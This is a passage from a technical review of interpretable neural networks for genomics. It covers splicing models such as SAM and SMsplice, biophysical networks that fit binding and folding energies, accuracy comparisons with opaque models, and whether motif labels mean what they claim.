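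The third test compared SAM with experiments that reduced the amount of one RBP in human cells and recorded which exons the cells then included more or less often. To imitate this, Gupta and colleagues deleted all of that protein's sites from the motif layer and ran the Aggregator again. SAM did better than chance at predicting the direction of the changes and whether a change would be larger or smaller than the median. The adjusted motifs gave better predictions than the originals. Close agreement was unlikely, because the experiments reduce a protein without eliminating it, and cells often compensate by changing the amounts of other proteins.

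Concept bottleneck researchers call this kind of change an intervention, and Espinosa Zarlenga regards it as a practical test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly. By this test, SAM's labels have some meaning, though beating chance is a modest standard.

Deleting motifs also shows whether a protein's predicted effect is in the direction biologists expect. Within exons, seven of the eight SR and related proteins had a positive effect on splicing in SAM. The eighth, SRSF10, is known as an unusual member of the family that can repress splicing. Of the 15 hnRNP proteins, nine had the expected negative effect, three had a positive effect and three had mixed effects.

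Some pressure to leak is probably unavoidable because SAM's list of concepts is incomplete. It covers 79 RBPs but has no unit for RNA folding, although Liao and colleagues showed that stem loops can cause skipping. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when a list lacks something important, a model that allows no leakage will predict poorly. He considers leakage potentially benign if the model still responds correctly to interventions. This is reasonable for people who mainly want good predictions, but biologists who want to know where TRA2A binds will be misled if the TRA2A unit also carries information about another protein.

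### The part that stays opaque

Gupta and colleagues mostly treat the Aggregator as an opaque box. It contains convolutions, an attention layer that spans 401 bases and a recurrent network that carries information over long distances. Two multiplications restrict what these layers can do. The first multiplies the attention layer's output by the motif scores, so the layer can only strengthen or weaken existing binding sites. The second multiplies the final result by the splice-site scores, so the Aggregator cannot predict a splice site where there is no meaningful splice-site score. Only about 2% of positions have one, but they include about 99% of the real sites.

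Improving the opaque part of a model can make its labelled part less meaningful. Replacing the Aggregator with a convolutional network like that of SpliceAI, a more accurate but opaque splicing model, improved splicing predictions but made the motifs worse. Koo and Eddy found a similar effect with pooling, where more capable later layers reduced the pressure on the first layer to learn whole motifs.

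Researchers have to delete motifs and rerun the Aggregator to find out how SAM reaches a prediction, much as they would with BPNet. In the gene *DNAH14*, for example, the splice sites of exon 54 are too weak to stand out alone. Deleting motifs one at a time showed that SAM finds this exon mainly because of binding sites inside it for RBM41 and TRA2A. With the original motifs, SAM missed the exon. That version had no TRA2A site there and gave weight to other sites that counted against the exon.

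It is possible to make the combining step readable as well. In SMsplice, McCue and Burge (2024), in *An interpretable model of pre-mRNA splicing for animal and plant genes*, replaced the opaque network with explicit sums. For example, the score of a 5′ splice site at position t is

s(t) = m(t) + Σ e(w) + Σ i(w)

where m is the score of the splice-site motif itself. The first sum adds a score e for each six-base word w in roughly the last 80 bases of the exon, and the second adds a score i for each word in roughly the first 80 bases of the intron. A standard algorithm then finds the arrangement of exons and introns with the highest total score for the whole gene, taking into account their typical lengths and number.

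On human genes, the splice-site motifs alone gave an F1 score of 23%. Adding the scores for six-base words raised it to 51%, and also requiring the sites to form a plausible arrangement raised it to 69%. To keep the calculation manageable, McCue and Burge left out RNA folding and the effects of more distant sequences. Every step is an explicit sum, so no later network could decode hidden information. But the scores belong to words rather than proteins, so researchers still have to work out which protein, if any, binds each word.

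## Can a model's parameters be physical quantities such as binding energies?

SMsplice's scores and ExplaiNN's weights are readable, but they have meaning only inside their models, and no instrument measures them. A binding energy is the same quantity whether a network infers it from sequencing data or a chemist measures it with purified protein. Some researchers therefore build networks whose layers compute a physical equation, and fit the energies in that equation by training.

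### From energy to occupancy

Consider a DNA site that is either empty or occupied by a protein. At equilibrium, the probability of each state is proportional to exp(−energy/kT), a rule called the Boltzmann distribution. Here kT is the typical energy of thermal motion, about 0.62 kcal/mol at 37 °C. Let the empty state have energy zero and the occupied state E − μ. E is the binding energy, which is more negative for a stronger site, and μ, the chemical potential, rises with the concentration of free protein. The two states then have weights of 1 and exp(−(E − μ)/kT), and dividing the second weight by the total gives the occupancy:

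P = exp(−(E − μ)/kT) / [1 + exp(−(E − μ)/kT)] = 1 / [1 + exp((E − μ)/kT)]

If each base contributes separately, as in a PWM, E is a sum over positions:

E = Σᵢ ε(bᵢ, i)

where bᵢ is the base at position i. The table of ε values is called an energy matrix. The energies add up, but their effects on occupancy do not:

| Binding energy lost | Site with E = μ | Site that starts 4 kT stronger |
|---|---|---|
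| None | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1 kT | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 2 kT | 0.12 | 0.88 |

A mutation that weakens binding by 2 kT nearly empties the weaker site but hardly changes the occupancy of the stronger one. A model that added up changes in occupancy would need an interaction term to fit this difference, even though the binding energies are additive.

In a network, this equation is a filter followed by a sigmoid. When binding is rare, the 1 in the denominator is much smaller than the other term, and occupancy is close to exp(−(E − μ)/kT). The exponential activation that helps filters learn whole motifs therefore also has a physical interpretation. tiSFM applies a sigmoid to its supplied motifs, and Balcı and colleagues say it was partly inspired by earlier networks built from biochemical equations.

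### Four states at a bacterial promoter

Regulating a gene usually involves more than one protein. Tareen and Kinney (2020), in *Biophysical models of cis-regulation as interpretable neural networks*, showed that all equilibrium models of this kind fit into three layers. The first layer holds the energies of individual interactions, the second computes the probability of each possible state, and the third averages the activities of the states:

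P_s = exp(−G_s) / Σ exp(−G_s′) and t = Σ α_s P_s

G_s is the sum of the interaction energies present in state s, in units of kT, and α_s is the activity of that state.

Their example is the *lac* promoter of the bacterium *E. coli*. There, a protein called CRP helps RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, to bind. Here are the four states with invented binding energies of 0 for CRP and 4 kT for the polymerase, and an attraction of −4.7 kT between the two proteins:

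| State | Energy (kT) | Weight | Probability | Transcription? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | No |
| CRP only | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | No |
| Polymerase only | 4 | 0.02 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Both | 0 + 4 − 4.7 = −0.7 | 2.01 | 0.50 | Yes |

With CRP, the polymerase occupies the promoter about half of the time, compared with about 2% without it. One number, the interaction energy, thus represents a heterotypic interaction.

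Tareen and Kinney trained this network on data that Kinney and other colleagues had published in 2010. Those researchers mutated 75 bases of the promoter, used about 50,000 variants to drive expression of a fluorescent protein, and sorted the cells into ten bins by brightness. In the network, two energy matrices compute the binding energies from the sequence. A small unlabelled network then converts the transcription rate into a probability for each bin, so that quirks of the sorting don't distort the energies.

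The matrices had correlations of 0.986 and 0.994 with those in the original analysis, and the interaction energy was −2.9 kcal/mol, compared with −3.3 ± 0.4 in the original. Because both analyses fitted the same equation to the same data, their agreement shows that ordinary network training can replace the older fitting method, but not that the energies are right. The training took 15 minutes on a laptop, while the older method took about a week on a computer cluster.

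Assuming equilibrium leaves out processes that run mainly in one direction. Tareen and Kinney showed that kinetic models, whose parameters are the rates of moving from one state to another, can also be expressed in three layers. They gave the equations for the start of transcription but did not fit them to data.

### A fly gene in 223 layers

Liu, Barr and Reinitz (2019), in *Fully Interpretable Deep Learning Model of Transcriptional Control*, turned a more elaborate model into a neural network that predicts the activity of *eve*, a gene expressed in seven stripes in the fruit fly embryo. The network also uses the measured concentrations of nine TFs at 58 positions along the embryo, because nuclei with the same DNA can differ in *eve* activity.

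The first layers find binding sites with PWMs that came from experiments and convert the scores to affinities. A recurrent layer then computes the occupancy of each site, considering every way in which the TFs can bind without overlapping. The next layers apply rules about how bound TFs affect one another. For example, proteins called quenchers weaken nearby activators:

effective occupancy = f · Πⱼ [1 − d(j) · q · fⱼ]

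Here f is the activator's occupancy, fⱼ is the occupancy of a quencher j bases away, and q is the quencher's strength, between 0 and 1. The factor d(j) is 1 up to 100 bases and falls to 0 at 150. Suppose an activator has an occupancy of 0.8, and a quencher with a strength of 0.5 and an occupancy of 0.6 sits 50 bases away. The activator's effective occupancy is 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56. If the quencher were 125 bases away, the effective occupancy would be 0.68. The last layer adds up the remaining activation and passes it through a sigmoid.

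The network has 223 layers but only 52 unknown parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it on four artificial combinations of two *eve* enhancers, then tested it on enhancers it had not seen. For an enhancer from a closely related fly, it predicted the stripe in the right place but with too little activity. Its predictions were good for two enhancers from more distant flies, whose sequences have diverged completely.

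These tests support the model's predictions but do not check its parameter values. The PWMs and the roles of the TFs came from separate experiments, but Liu and colleagues did not compare the fitted values with measurements. A parameter can have an exact definition in an equation without being a physical quantity. For example, it is hard to see what one would measure to check the quenching strength, because the rule summarises what quenchers do without deriving it from physics.

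### Predicted energies and purified proteins

BoltzNet has had a much more direct test. Lally, Gómez-Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive biophysical neural network modeling of a compendium of in vivo transcription*, mapped the binding of 139 *E. coli* TFs with ChIP-seq and obtained working BoltzNet models for 124 of them. Each model has a single filter, an energy matrix 25 bases wide, which scores every position on both strands of a 101-base sequence. An exponential converts these energies to affinities, and the model adds them up. In units of kT, the sequence as a whole then has the effective energy

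E_eff = −ln Σᵢ exp(−Eᵢ)

Two equal sites therefore act like one site that is 0.7 kT stronger than either, and about seven equal sites act like one that is 2 kT stronger. The formula assumes that only one protein molecule binds the sequence at a time.

A small unlabelled network predicts the ChIP-seq signal in each experiment from this total alone. The experiments used different amounts of protein. The network learned that the signal is higher and levels off more with more protein, as the occupancy equation predicts.

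To check the predicted energies, Lally and colleagues attached pieces of DNA to glass probes and dipped them into solutions of purified protein. They calculated the binding energy from the rates at which the protein bound and came off. They tested five TFs on sites from the genome and new sites designed with BoltzNet, including some predicted to be stronger than any in the genome. None of these measurements were used in training. The R² between predicted and measured energies ranged from 0.51 to 0.99 across the five TFs, where 1 is perfect agreement.

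Part of this agreement is easy to achieve, because the test included sites meant for other TFs, which the tested TF should bind weakly. But two other methods trained on the ChIP-seq data did worse. ProBound, which also fits explicit binding energies, reached an R² of 0.76 for the TF PdhR, compared with 0.93 for a BoltzNet model trained on the same five experiments. For the other four TFs, ProBound's R² was at most 0.39. BPNet, evaluated by summing its attribution scores, did worse than BoltzNet for all five TFs. Both methods could distinguish real sites from irrelevant DNA but often failed to predict which real sites were stronger.

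The comparison is somewhat unfair to both ProBound, which was designed for a different kind of experiment, and attribution scores, which are not meant to be energies. Nagai and colleagues report that opaque networks trained on binding profiles learn motif preferences that align with biophysical measurements, so a network may not need physical layers to learn roughly the right preferences.

BoltzNet's energies are relative, so Lally and colleagues used the laboratory measurements to put them on an absolute scale. They could then use the energies in calculations outside the network. For each of the five TFs, they estimated that more than 79% of the protein molecules in a cell are bound to DNA outside their specific sites, though this depends on an estimate of the cell's volume. They leave open whether the approach will work in other organisms. A single energy matrix has no term for interactions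 between proteins, which matter even in some bacterial genes.

### Two energies in one protein

A mutation in a protein can weaken its binding in two ways. It can change the surface that touches the partner, or it can make the protein less likely to fold at all. Let F be the energy of folding and B the energy of binding, both in kT and negative when favourable. If the protein can be unfolded, folded, or folded and bound, the Boltzmann distribution gives

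fraction bound = 1 / (1 + e^B + e^(B + F))

Without the partner, only the first two states remain, and

fraction folded = 1 / (1 + e^F)

In this invented example, two different mutations have exactly the same effect on binding:

| Variant | F | B | Fraction bound | Fraction folded without partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −2 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Weaker binding | −1 | −1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
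| Less stable folding | +1 | −2 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

An experiment that measured only binding could not distinguish the two mutations. A second experiment that measures how much of the protein is folded gives F directly, and the binding measurement then gives B.

Combining mutations can also separate the two energies. Suppose a further mutation raises F by 2 kT. It lowers the fraction bound to 0.42 when added to the variant with weaker binding and to 0.26 when added to the less stable variant, even though the two variants gave the same result alone.

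Tareen, Kooshkbaghi and colleagues (2022) used this second approach in MAVE-NN, a software package that fits such models to experiments on thousands of variants at once. They applied it to GB1, a small part of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies, using another group's binding measurements for all 1,045 single mutants and nearly all double mutants. The three-state model inferred separate folding and binding energies for each single mutation. The inferred folding energies agreed moderately well (R² = 0.57) with a third group's measurements of thermal stability for 812 of the single mutants.

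The fit would have failed without any double mutants, because measurements of single mutants can't separate a mutation's energy from the shape of the curve that converts energy to signal. About 500 double mutants, or 0.1% of those possible, were enough to recover the curve in a simpler additive model of the same data.

Ben Lehner's group in Barcelona measures both the binding and the abundance of proteins. In *MoCHI* (2024), Faure and Lehner describe software that fits one network to several experiments at once. The experiments use yeast that can grow only if two halves of an enzyme come together. To measure binding, the researchers attach one half to the protein and the other to its partner. To measure abundance, they attach one half to the protein and have the cell make a large amount of the other. The halves then meet by chance, so growth depends on how much of the protein there is. In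 the model, abundance serves as a measure of folding.

For KRAS, a protein often mutated in cancer, the group measured abundance and binding to six partners. For each mutation, the network has one folding energy, shared by all the experiments, and a separate binding energy for each partner. The inferred energies correlated with earlier laboratory measurements at 0.95 to 0.98. The correlations were 0.70 to 0.89 for PDZ3, part of a protein found at nerve synapses, and 0.80 to 0.92 for folding energies inferred from the GB1 data.

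These comparisons include only energies that the model inferred with confidence. A correlation cannot reveal an error in the overall scale, because doubling every energy would leave it unchanged. Even so, the comparisons test the parameters themselves, and few of the labelled networks for DNA and RNA have had such a test.

### When the equation is wrong

Every inferred energy depends on the equation that contains it. If the equation leaves out part of the mechanism, training will adjust the energies to compensate, and they can be precise but wrong. Zeitlinger and colleagues' objection to built-in knowledge applies here too.

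The Lehner group's model, for example, assumes that mutations change a protein's abundance mainly by changing its folding. *The energetic and allosteric landscape for KRAS inhibition*, which reports the KRAS experiments, acknowledges that degradation and other cellular processes can also change abundance and skew the inferred energies. If a mutation in the invented protein above leaves the folding energy at −1 kT but causes the cell to destroy 63% of the protein, the abundance measurement falls from 0.73 to 0.27, and the model's estimate of the folding energy is +1 kT. More data of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

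Error bars do not rule out this problem. MAVE-NN estimated the *lac* interaction energy at −2.60 ± 0.02 kcal/mol, using the same 2010 data that had earlier given −2.9 and −3.3 ± 0.4. The gap between −2.6 and −3.3 is a threefold difference in how much CRP favours the polymerase's binding. The narrow error bar came from simulating data with the fitted model and refitting the model to them, which assumes that the equation is correct. Some parameters also have no unique value, because changes elsewhere in the model can compensate for changes in them.

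A poor fit can sometimes show that a model's equation is wrong. Tareen and colleagues estimated from repeat experiments that the sequence of a 5′ splice site carries at least 0.46 bits of information about how much a cell uses the site. A model that adds up one contribution per base captured 0.26 bits, and a model that also includes every pair of bases captured 0.37. A black-box model captured 0.46, so both simpler equations must leave out part of the relationship between sequence and usage.

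A good fit to sequencing data is less informative than a comparison with purified protein. Of the five transcription factors in the BoltzNet tests, AllR had the ProBound energies most closely related to the ChIP-seq signal across the genome, but those energies were the least accurate when compared with purified protein. Nobody could have found this error from the sequencing data alone.

The AllR result is also the best reply to the objection. ProBound's energies were wrong, but an experiment could show this because they were predictions of a physical quantity. An ExplaiNN weight does not predict a physical quantity, so no measurement of a purified protein can show that it is wrong. However, this reply is convincing only where someone does the experiment. Lally and colleagues measured binding energies for five of their 124 modelled TFs, and no comparable measurement exists for the quenching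 strengths in the fly model.

Researchers can also test the equation itself. *Deciphering Enhancer Sequence Using Thermodynamics-Based Models and Convolutional Neural Networks* compares equations with different mechanisms of activation, repression and cooperation on the same fruit fly enhancers. The comparison also includes a convolutional network with none of these mechanisms built in.

Researchers can also write the physical equation after building a statistical model. *Inference and Visualization of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* starts with a flexible statistical model of all 262,144 variants of the Shine–Dalgarno sequence, a motif that helps bacteria start making a protein. Plots of the results showed ridges of high activity connecting versions of the motif at different distances from the start of the gene. This pattern led the researchers to a new thermodynamic model.

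## How much accuracy do the constraints cost?

Few constrained models have parameters that anyone can check against purified protein. Their designers usually compare predictions instead. They train an opaque network on the same data, and if the constrained model does about as well, they conclude that the constraint cost little. The results so far range from a clear loss to a clear win:

| Constrained model | Task | Opaque rival | Metric | Constrained model's score against rival's | Gap |
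|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplaiNN | Binding of 50 human TFs | DanQ | AU-PR | Slightly lower | Small loss |
| ExplaiNN | Fly enhancers, developmental | DeepSTARR | Correlation | 0.61 against 0.68 | −0.07 |
| ExplaiNN | Fly enhancers, housekeeping | DeepSTARR | Correlation | 0.71 against 0.74 | −0.03 |
| tiSFM | Accessibility in eight immune lineages | AI-TAC | R² | Higher in all eight | Win |
| Random-exon splicing model | Inclusion of 70-base exons | Recurrent network and transformer | Match to measured PSI | Comparable | About none |
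| SAM | Splice sites in human genes | SpliceAI | Share of sites found | Lower | Loss |
| ARGMINN | Six simulated datasets | Small convolutional network | Mean AU-ROC | 0.966 against 0.928 | +0.04 |
| ARGMINN | Five experimental datasets | Small convolutional network | Mean AU-ROC | 0.830 against 0.833 | −0.003 |

The fly experiment measured how strongly short pieces of DNA drive a gene, once with a developmental promoter and once with a housekeeping promoter, the kind found at genes that most cells need. Squaring the correlations shows that ExplaiNN explains 37% of the variation for developmental enhancers and DeepSTARR explains 46%. For housekeeping enhancers, ExplaiNN explains 50% and DeepSTARR 55%.

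Opaque networks aren't always more accurate than interpretable ones. On the 50 TFs, Novakovsky and colleagues found that ExplaiNN did better than three ordinary convolutional networks, one of which had three convolutional layers, and that only DanQ did better than ExplaiNN. tiSFM, with about 1.0 million parameters, outperformed AI-TAC, which has 3.0 million.

### Missing interactions or missing features

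One explanation for these results is that a constraint reduces accuracy only slightly where separate motifs account for most of the signal, and more where motifs interact or where the model has no unit to represent a relevant feature.

In simulated data, researchers set the rules that determine each sequence's class, and the results support the first half of this claim. When a single motif determined the class, Tseng and colleagues found that ExplaiNN classified 89.5% of sequences correctly and ARGMINN 89.8%. The gap was wide only in the REST test in which the class depended on how the two half-sites were arranged.

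Real enhancers are harder to interpret. Novakovsky and colleagues attribute ExplaiNN's worse performance than DeepSTARR on the fly data to interactions between motifs, but DeepSTARR also has four convolutional layers to ExplaiNN's one, so its advantage could come from depth. Duncan, Mitchell and Moses (2024), in *Improving the performance of supervised deep learning for regulatory genomics*, trained a network that helps to separate these two explanations. Like ExplaiNN, it has a single convolutional layer, with 256 filters that are each 19 bases wide, but its later layers can combine different motifs. They compared it with DeepSTARR and with an ExplaiNN model of 256 units.

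They then gave all three networks more varied training data. For each stretch of fly DNA, they added the corresponding stretches from related species, about 55 on average, assuming that most of these still have the same function. DeepSTARR's correlation rose from 0.661 to 0.689 for developmental enhancers and from 0.741 to 0.779 for housekeeping ones. The one-layer network also gained more than ExplaiNN did. Since it is no deeper than ExplaiNN, depth cannot explain this difference, which Duncan and colleagues attribute to ExplaiNN's inability to combine different motifs. If they are right, the accuracy gap between additive and less constrained networks will tend to grow as training data improve, because the less constrained networks can learn more from the data.

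The spacing effects that DeepSTARR learned and ExplaiNN missed involved housekeeping transcription factors, yet ExplaiNN loses more accuracy for developmental enhancers than for housekeeping ones, which fits this account less well. Nobody has shown which interactions, if any, explain the larger loss.

The immune-cell data suggest that interactions improve accuracy but aren't essential. Balcı and colleagues removed parts of tiSFM and retrained it. Without its interaction matrix, the model is close to a plain sum over motifs, yet it still beat AI-TAC once training could adjust the motifs. Restoring the matrix gave the largest further improvement. A linear model that received only the best match score for each motif did worse, even with the same motifs, which suggests that tiSFM's trainable thresholds and pooling also matter. A simple model can therefore lose accuracy because it measures each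 motif crudely, even if it has the right motifs and no interactions are missing.

In splicing, missing features seem to matter more. Liao and colleagues first tried an existing method that scores exons by the short words they contain, and it predicted their random exons less accurately than the two opaque networks. Their own model also adds up contributions, but it matched the networks' accuracy. It also has longer filters, the predicted folding of the RNA, and strengths that vary along the exon. Most of the word-scoring method's loss in accuracy therefore probably came from the features it left out rather than from adding up contributions.

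SAM's accuracy also depends on its list of features. When Gupta and colleagues gave it fixed motifs for only 18 RNA-binding proteins, it found 56.8% of splice sites, compared with about two-thirds when it had all 79. SpliceAI can use any sequence pattern within 10,000 bases, including patterns that the motifs for those 79 proteins do not cover. The list is not the only limit on SAM's accuracy, because a more flexible Aggregator also improved its predictions.

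### Spurious signals

Tseng and colleagues offer a more favourable explanation of lost accuracy. An opaque network can use anything that helps it predict, including the proportion of G and C in a region, or motifs too rare to be of general interest. A model that relies on recognisable motifs cannot use these signals, so its score may fall even though biologists have lost nothing they wanted. ARGMINN came first on the simulated data, where motifs were the only useful signal, but not on the experimental data, which contain many others.

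Their own scores count against this explanation. ExplaiNN also consists of single-motif detectors, and it had the highest AU-ROC on all five experimental datasets:

| Training data | ARGMINN | Convolutional network | ExplaiNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF binding, liver cancer cells | 0.848 | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| FOXA binding, liver cancer cells | 0.805 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| Accessibility, liver cancer cells | 0.816 | 0.812 | 0.824 |
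| Accessibility, HL-60 leukaemia cells | 0.833 | 0.842 | 0.853 |
| Accessibility, K562 leukaemia cells | 0.848 | 0.852 | 0.860 |

ExplaiNN did not score lower than the opaque network, which is evidence against the idea that interpretable models lose accuracy by giving up spurious signals. Perhaps some of its units picked up such signals, since a filter can respond to GC-rich DNA as easily as to a motif. But in that case, limiting each unit to one filter does not keep spurious signals out, and ARGMINN's lower score could equally come from a weakness in its design.

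Tseng and colleagues also trained the networks on simulated sequences whose background was 50% G and C, then tested them on backgrounds of 5% to 95%. ARGMINN lost the least accuracy. However, the training background was the same for positive and negative sequences, so composition could hardly have helped any network tell them apart. The result shows that ARGMINN is more robust to unfamiliar DNA, but it doesn't show that the other networks use composition in real data.

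The second test is stronger evidence. Some mutations change how accessible the surrounding DNA is, while others are merely correlated with those mutations. A network that relies on real binding sites should predict larger effects for the first kind. On a chromosome that Tseng and colleagues kept out of training, ARGMINN distinguished the two kinds much more accurately than the other architectures. A model may therefore be slightly worse at recognising accessible regions but better at predicting what a mutation will do, which is often what biologists want to know.

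A more direct test would use negative examples with the same composition as the positive ones, so that no network could use composition to tell them apart. Tseng and colleagues drew their negative examples from random places in the genome.

Splicing provides a similar hint. Some human exons are evolutionarily new, meaning that rodents and other mammals do not splice the same stretch as an exon. These exons tend to have weak splice sites, and their sequences still resemble the introns they came from. Gupta and colleagues found that every model had trouble with them, but SAM did moderately better than the others. SpliceAI may depend partly on traits that long-established exons share and new ones lack, though nobody has tested this.

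They also mutated SpliceAI's input one position at a time. Mutations at splice sites had large effects on its predictions, but mutations at the sites where the 79 proteins should bind had no more effect than mutations elsewhere. SAM did respond to changes at those sites, as expected of a model that receives them as input, so the contrast does not show that SpliceAI's other features are spurious. Some of them may be real signals that are not among SAM's named features.

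### The choice of rivals

Every accuracy gap in these comparisons depends on how good the baseline model is. Nagai and colleagues conclude that comparisons between architectures rarely show that one is clearly better. Improvements tend to come from many small refinements, so a network that gets more tuning can look like a better design. Researchers who introduce a constrained model have more reason to tune it than to tune the baseline.

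The fly data show roughly how much such details matter. Novakovsky and colleagues report a correlation of 0.68 for DeepSTARR on developmental enhancers. Duncan and colleagues trained the same design on the same data and got 0.661. This difference is more than a quarter of the gap between DeepSTARR and ExplaiNN, so we can be fairly confident that the gap exists, but not about its size.

ARGMINN was compared with a weak convolutional network. To keep the comparison even, Tseng and colleagues gave every network the same 8 to 20 filters and a similar overall capacity, and the convolutional network's dense layers had only 10 and 5 units. On the first set of simulated REST sites, the convolutional network classified only 77.1% of sequences correctly, well below even ExplaiNN. A larger one could probably have learned the rule. The limit on filters may have lowered ExplaiNN's accuracy too, since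 its accuracy on the 50 TFs kept rising until it had about 100 units. These scores show how each design performs with very few filters, but they are weak evidence of how much accuracy a biologist gives up by not using the best opaque network available.

The differences between the networks are also small compared with the uncertainty. Tseng and colleagues trained each network three times and kept the run with the best accuracy on the test set, which makes every score slightly too high. A gap of 0.003 is therefore not evidence that one network is more accurate than another. ExplaiNN's lead is more believable because it appears in all five experimental datasets.

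AI-TAC was a better baseline because its designers had optimised it extensively for the immune-cell data. But Balcı and colleagues changed the task by standardising the data and merging cell types. They developed tiSFM's architecture for this new task, but retrained AI-TAC without changing the architecture that had been tuned for the original one.

The networks used for comparison are also fairly old. DanQ dates from 2016, SpliceAI from 2019, and AI-TAC and DeepSTARR from the early 2020s. None of the comparisons in the first table includes ChromBPNet, Borzoi or AlphaGenome, a more recent network that predicts many kinds of measurement at once. This could matter because, according to Nagai and colleagues, networks that learn from many experiments together have in effect a larger training set, and those that learn full profiles predict the effects of single-base changes substantially better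 than those that learn yes-or-no labels.

In these comparisons, ExplaiNN, tiSFM and ARGMINN predicted a few numbers for each region of 200 to 500 bases. A constrained model that matches an opaque network on this kind of task may not match one on long sequences or detailed profiles. SAM is the only model in the table that works on whole genes, and it is less accurate than the model it was compared with.

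### Ten named features

A stricter approach uses no neural network. Researchers define named features, compute them for every sequence, and fit a model small enough to read in full. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates this process.

Some of SeqMaestro's features are simple, such as whether a certain position holds an A or how often a six-base word occurs. Others are short programs that a large language model writes from a description of the task and a sample of labelled sequences. One such program counts the CU pairs just before an exon and subtracts the number of UG pairs just after it. SeqMaestro fits three kinds of readable model to the features. Logistic regression gives each feature one weight, an additive model gives each feature a curve, and a decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests. The software then discards the least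 useful features, without input from the language model, until ten remain.

Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) introduced the tree method in *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees*. A tree that can split only on single bases has to grow very deep to express anything complicated, which makes it hard to read and worse at generalising. Their method uses the language model to generate new features at each branch, suited to the sequences that reach it.

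Saveliev and colleagues tested SeqMaestro on four biological questions, one of them with three different stretches of RNA. For comparison they used simple baselines, most of which count single bases or pairs of adjacent bases, and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of too many small trees for anyone to follow. All scores are AU-ROC on sequences that the models had not seen:

| Question | Simple baseline | Readable model, ten features | Readable model, all features | Boosted trees |
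|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where a repressive mark returns first after DNA replication | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.858 |
| Where RNA polymerase pauses | 0.875 | 0.960 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Which RNAs depend on the protein eIF4E, from the 30 bases before the coding region | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.640 |
| The same, from the first 150 coding bases | 0.876 | 0.872 | 0.877 | 0.868 |
| The same, from the last 100 bases of the RNA | 0.754 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.726 |
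| Whether the protein PTBP1 silences or enhances an exon | 0.743 | 0.875 | 0.864 | 0.857 |

Cutting the models to ten features lowered their scores by 0.018 on polymerase pausing and by almost nothing on the other tasks. The boosted trees scored higher than the readable models only on pausing. But the small differences are not reliable, because each readable model's score is the best of nine and each boosted-tree score is the best of four, and the PTBP1 test had only 178 exons.

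High scores were also easy to get on some of these questions. In three of the six rows, a baseline that counts bases or pairs of bases matched or beat the ten-feature model. The ten-feature model's clearest gains over this baseline are for pausing and PTBP1.

For PTBP1, the score depended heavily on the choice of features and also on the form of the model. The best model using ten features drawn from single positions and short words scored 0.656. The best using ten features written by the language model scored 0.875, because the useful signal is the amount of C and U in whole regions on either side of the exon, which a few positions or words cannot express. That model was additive, and a decision tree that also used features from the language model scored 0.725.

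The boosted trees use the same kinds of features as the readable models, so their results cannot show what those features leave out. Saveliev and colleagues did not set out to compare SeqMaestro with deep networks that read the raw sequence, and it is unknown how far SeqMaestro would trail them in accuracy on these questions.

In their results, a measure of how often C is followed by G scored 0.84 by itself for the repressive mark. This signal is probably part of the mechanism, because a protein called KDM2B binds to these CG pairs when they are unmethylated and helps recruit the enzymes that deposit the mark. Tseng and colleagues would still class it as spurious because it measures composition. A model that could use only conventional motifs might miss this signal and so lose accuracy that comes from real biology.

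## Do the labelled parts mean what their labels say?

A biologist who labels a filter "CTCF" usually means both that the filter detects CTCF's motif and that its effect on the prediction comes from CTCF binding there. The label for SeqMaestro's repressive-mark feature needed only to describe a sequence pattern, because the feature measures how often a G follows a C. Separate experiments linked it to the protein KDM2B. Many labelled networks instead use a protein's name from the start, often because of a match in a motif database.

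### Matches in a database

In *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, Koo and Eddy compared each filter with the 12 motifs they had planted and with the whole JASPAR vertebrate collection. In the network with no pooling between its two convolutional layers, 24% of first-layer filters (about seven of 30) matched a motif in JASPAR, but only 0.7% matched a planted one. Nearly all the filters with a JASPAR match would therefore be named after a protein whose motif they had not planted.

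Some of these matches are due to chance. Koo and Eddy accepted matches with an E-value of up to 0.1, where the E-value is the number of equally good matches expected by chance across the database. At that threshold, roughly one meaningless filter in ten will match an entry. Many of the other matches probably occur because a filter has learned a fragment of one protein's motif, which can resemble part of another's. In a network with pool size 2 and filters only three bases wide, too short to hold any planted motif, 23% of filters still matched a JASPAR entry.

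A filter that matches no known motif can still help a network make predictions. Hepkema, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the impact of sequence motifs on gene regulation using single-cell data*, built scover, a network that predicts gene expression in groups of similar cells. It finds the best match for each of 600 filters in a promoter and adds up their weighted contributions. On data from human kidneys, scover explained 15% of the variance on average, but only 9% without the filters that matched no known motif.

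Many of these filters were rich in G and C or resembled the motifs of the ETS family of TFs. Another control suggests that some of scover's accuracy does not come from motifs. When Hepkema and colleagues shuffled the bases within each promoter, which destroys motifs but keeps the base composition, scover still explained 5% of the variance.

Even a filter with the right motif can have a misleading weight. Novakovsky and colleagues found several CTCF-like units in ExplaiNN with negative weights for CTCF binding. Taken literally, these weights mean that a CTCF motif makes CTCF less likely to bind. But the units' importance scores for CTCF were close to zero, so the model hardly used these units. Some CEBP and Ets units had the same problem. A likely reason is that the gradient for a weight is proportional to its unit's output, so if the output is nearly always zero, training barely changes the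 weight, which can stay near its random starting value.

### One motif, several proteins

Even a perfect match may leave several related proteins as candidates, as with tiSFM's coefficient for Hoxc9, which probably reflects Hoxa9.

Hepkema and colleagues used gene expression to narrow the choice. For each family of similar motifs, they measured how its influence on scover's predictions varied across groups of kidney cells, then looked for TFs whose own expression varied in the same way. YY1 and YY2 bind very similar motifs, but YY1's expression followed the motif's influence more closely. In mouse tissues the two genes' expression matched the motif's influence about equally well, and they favoured Yy1 because cells express more of it.

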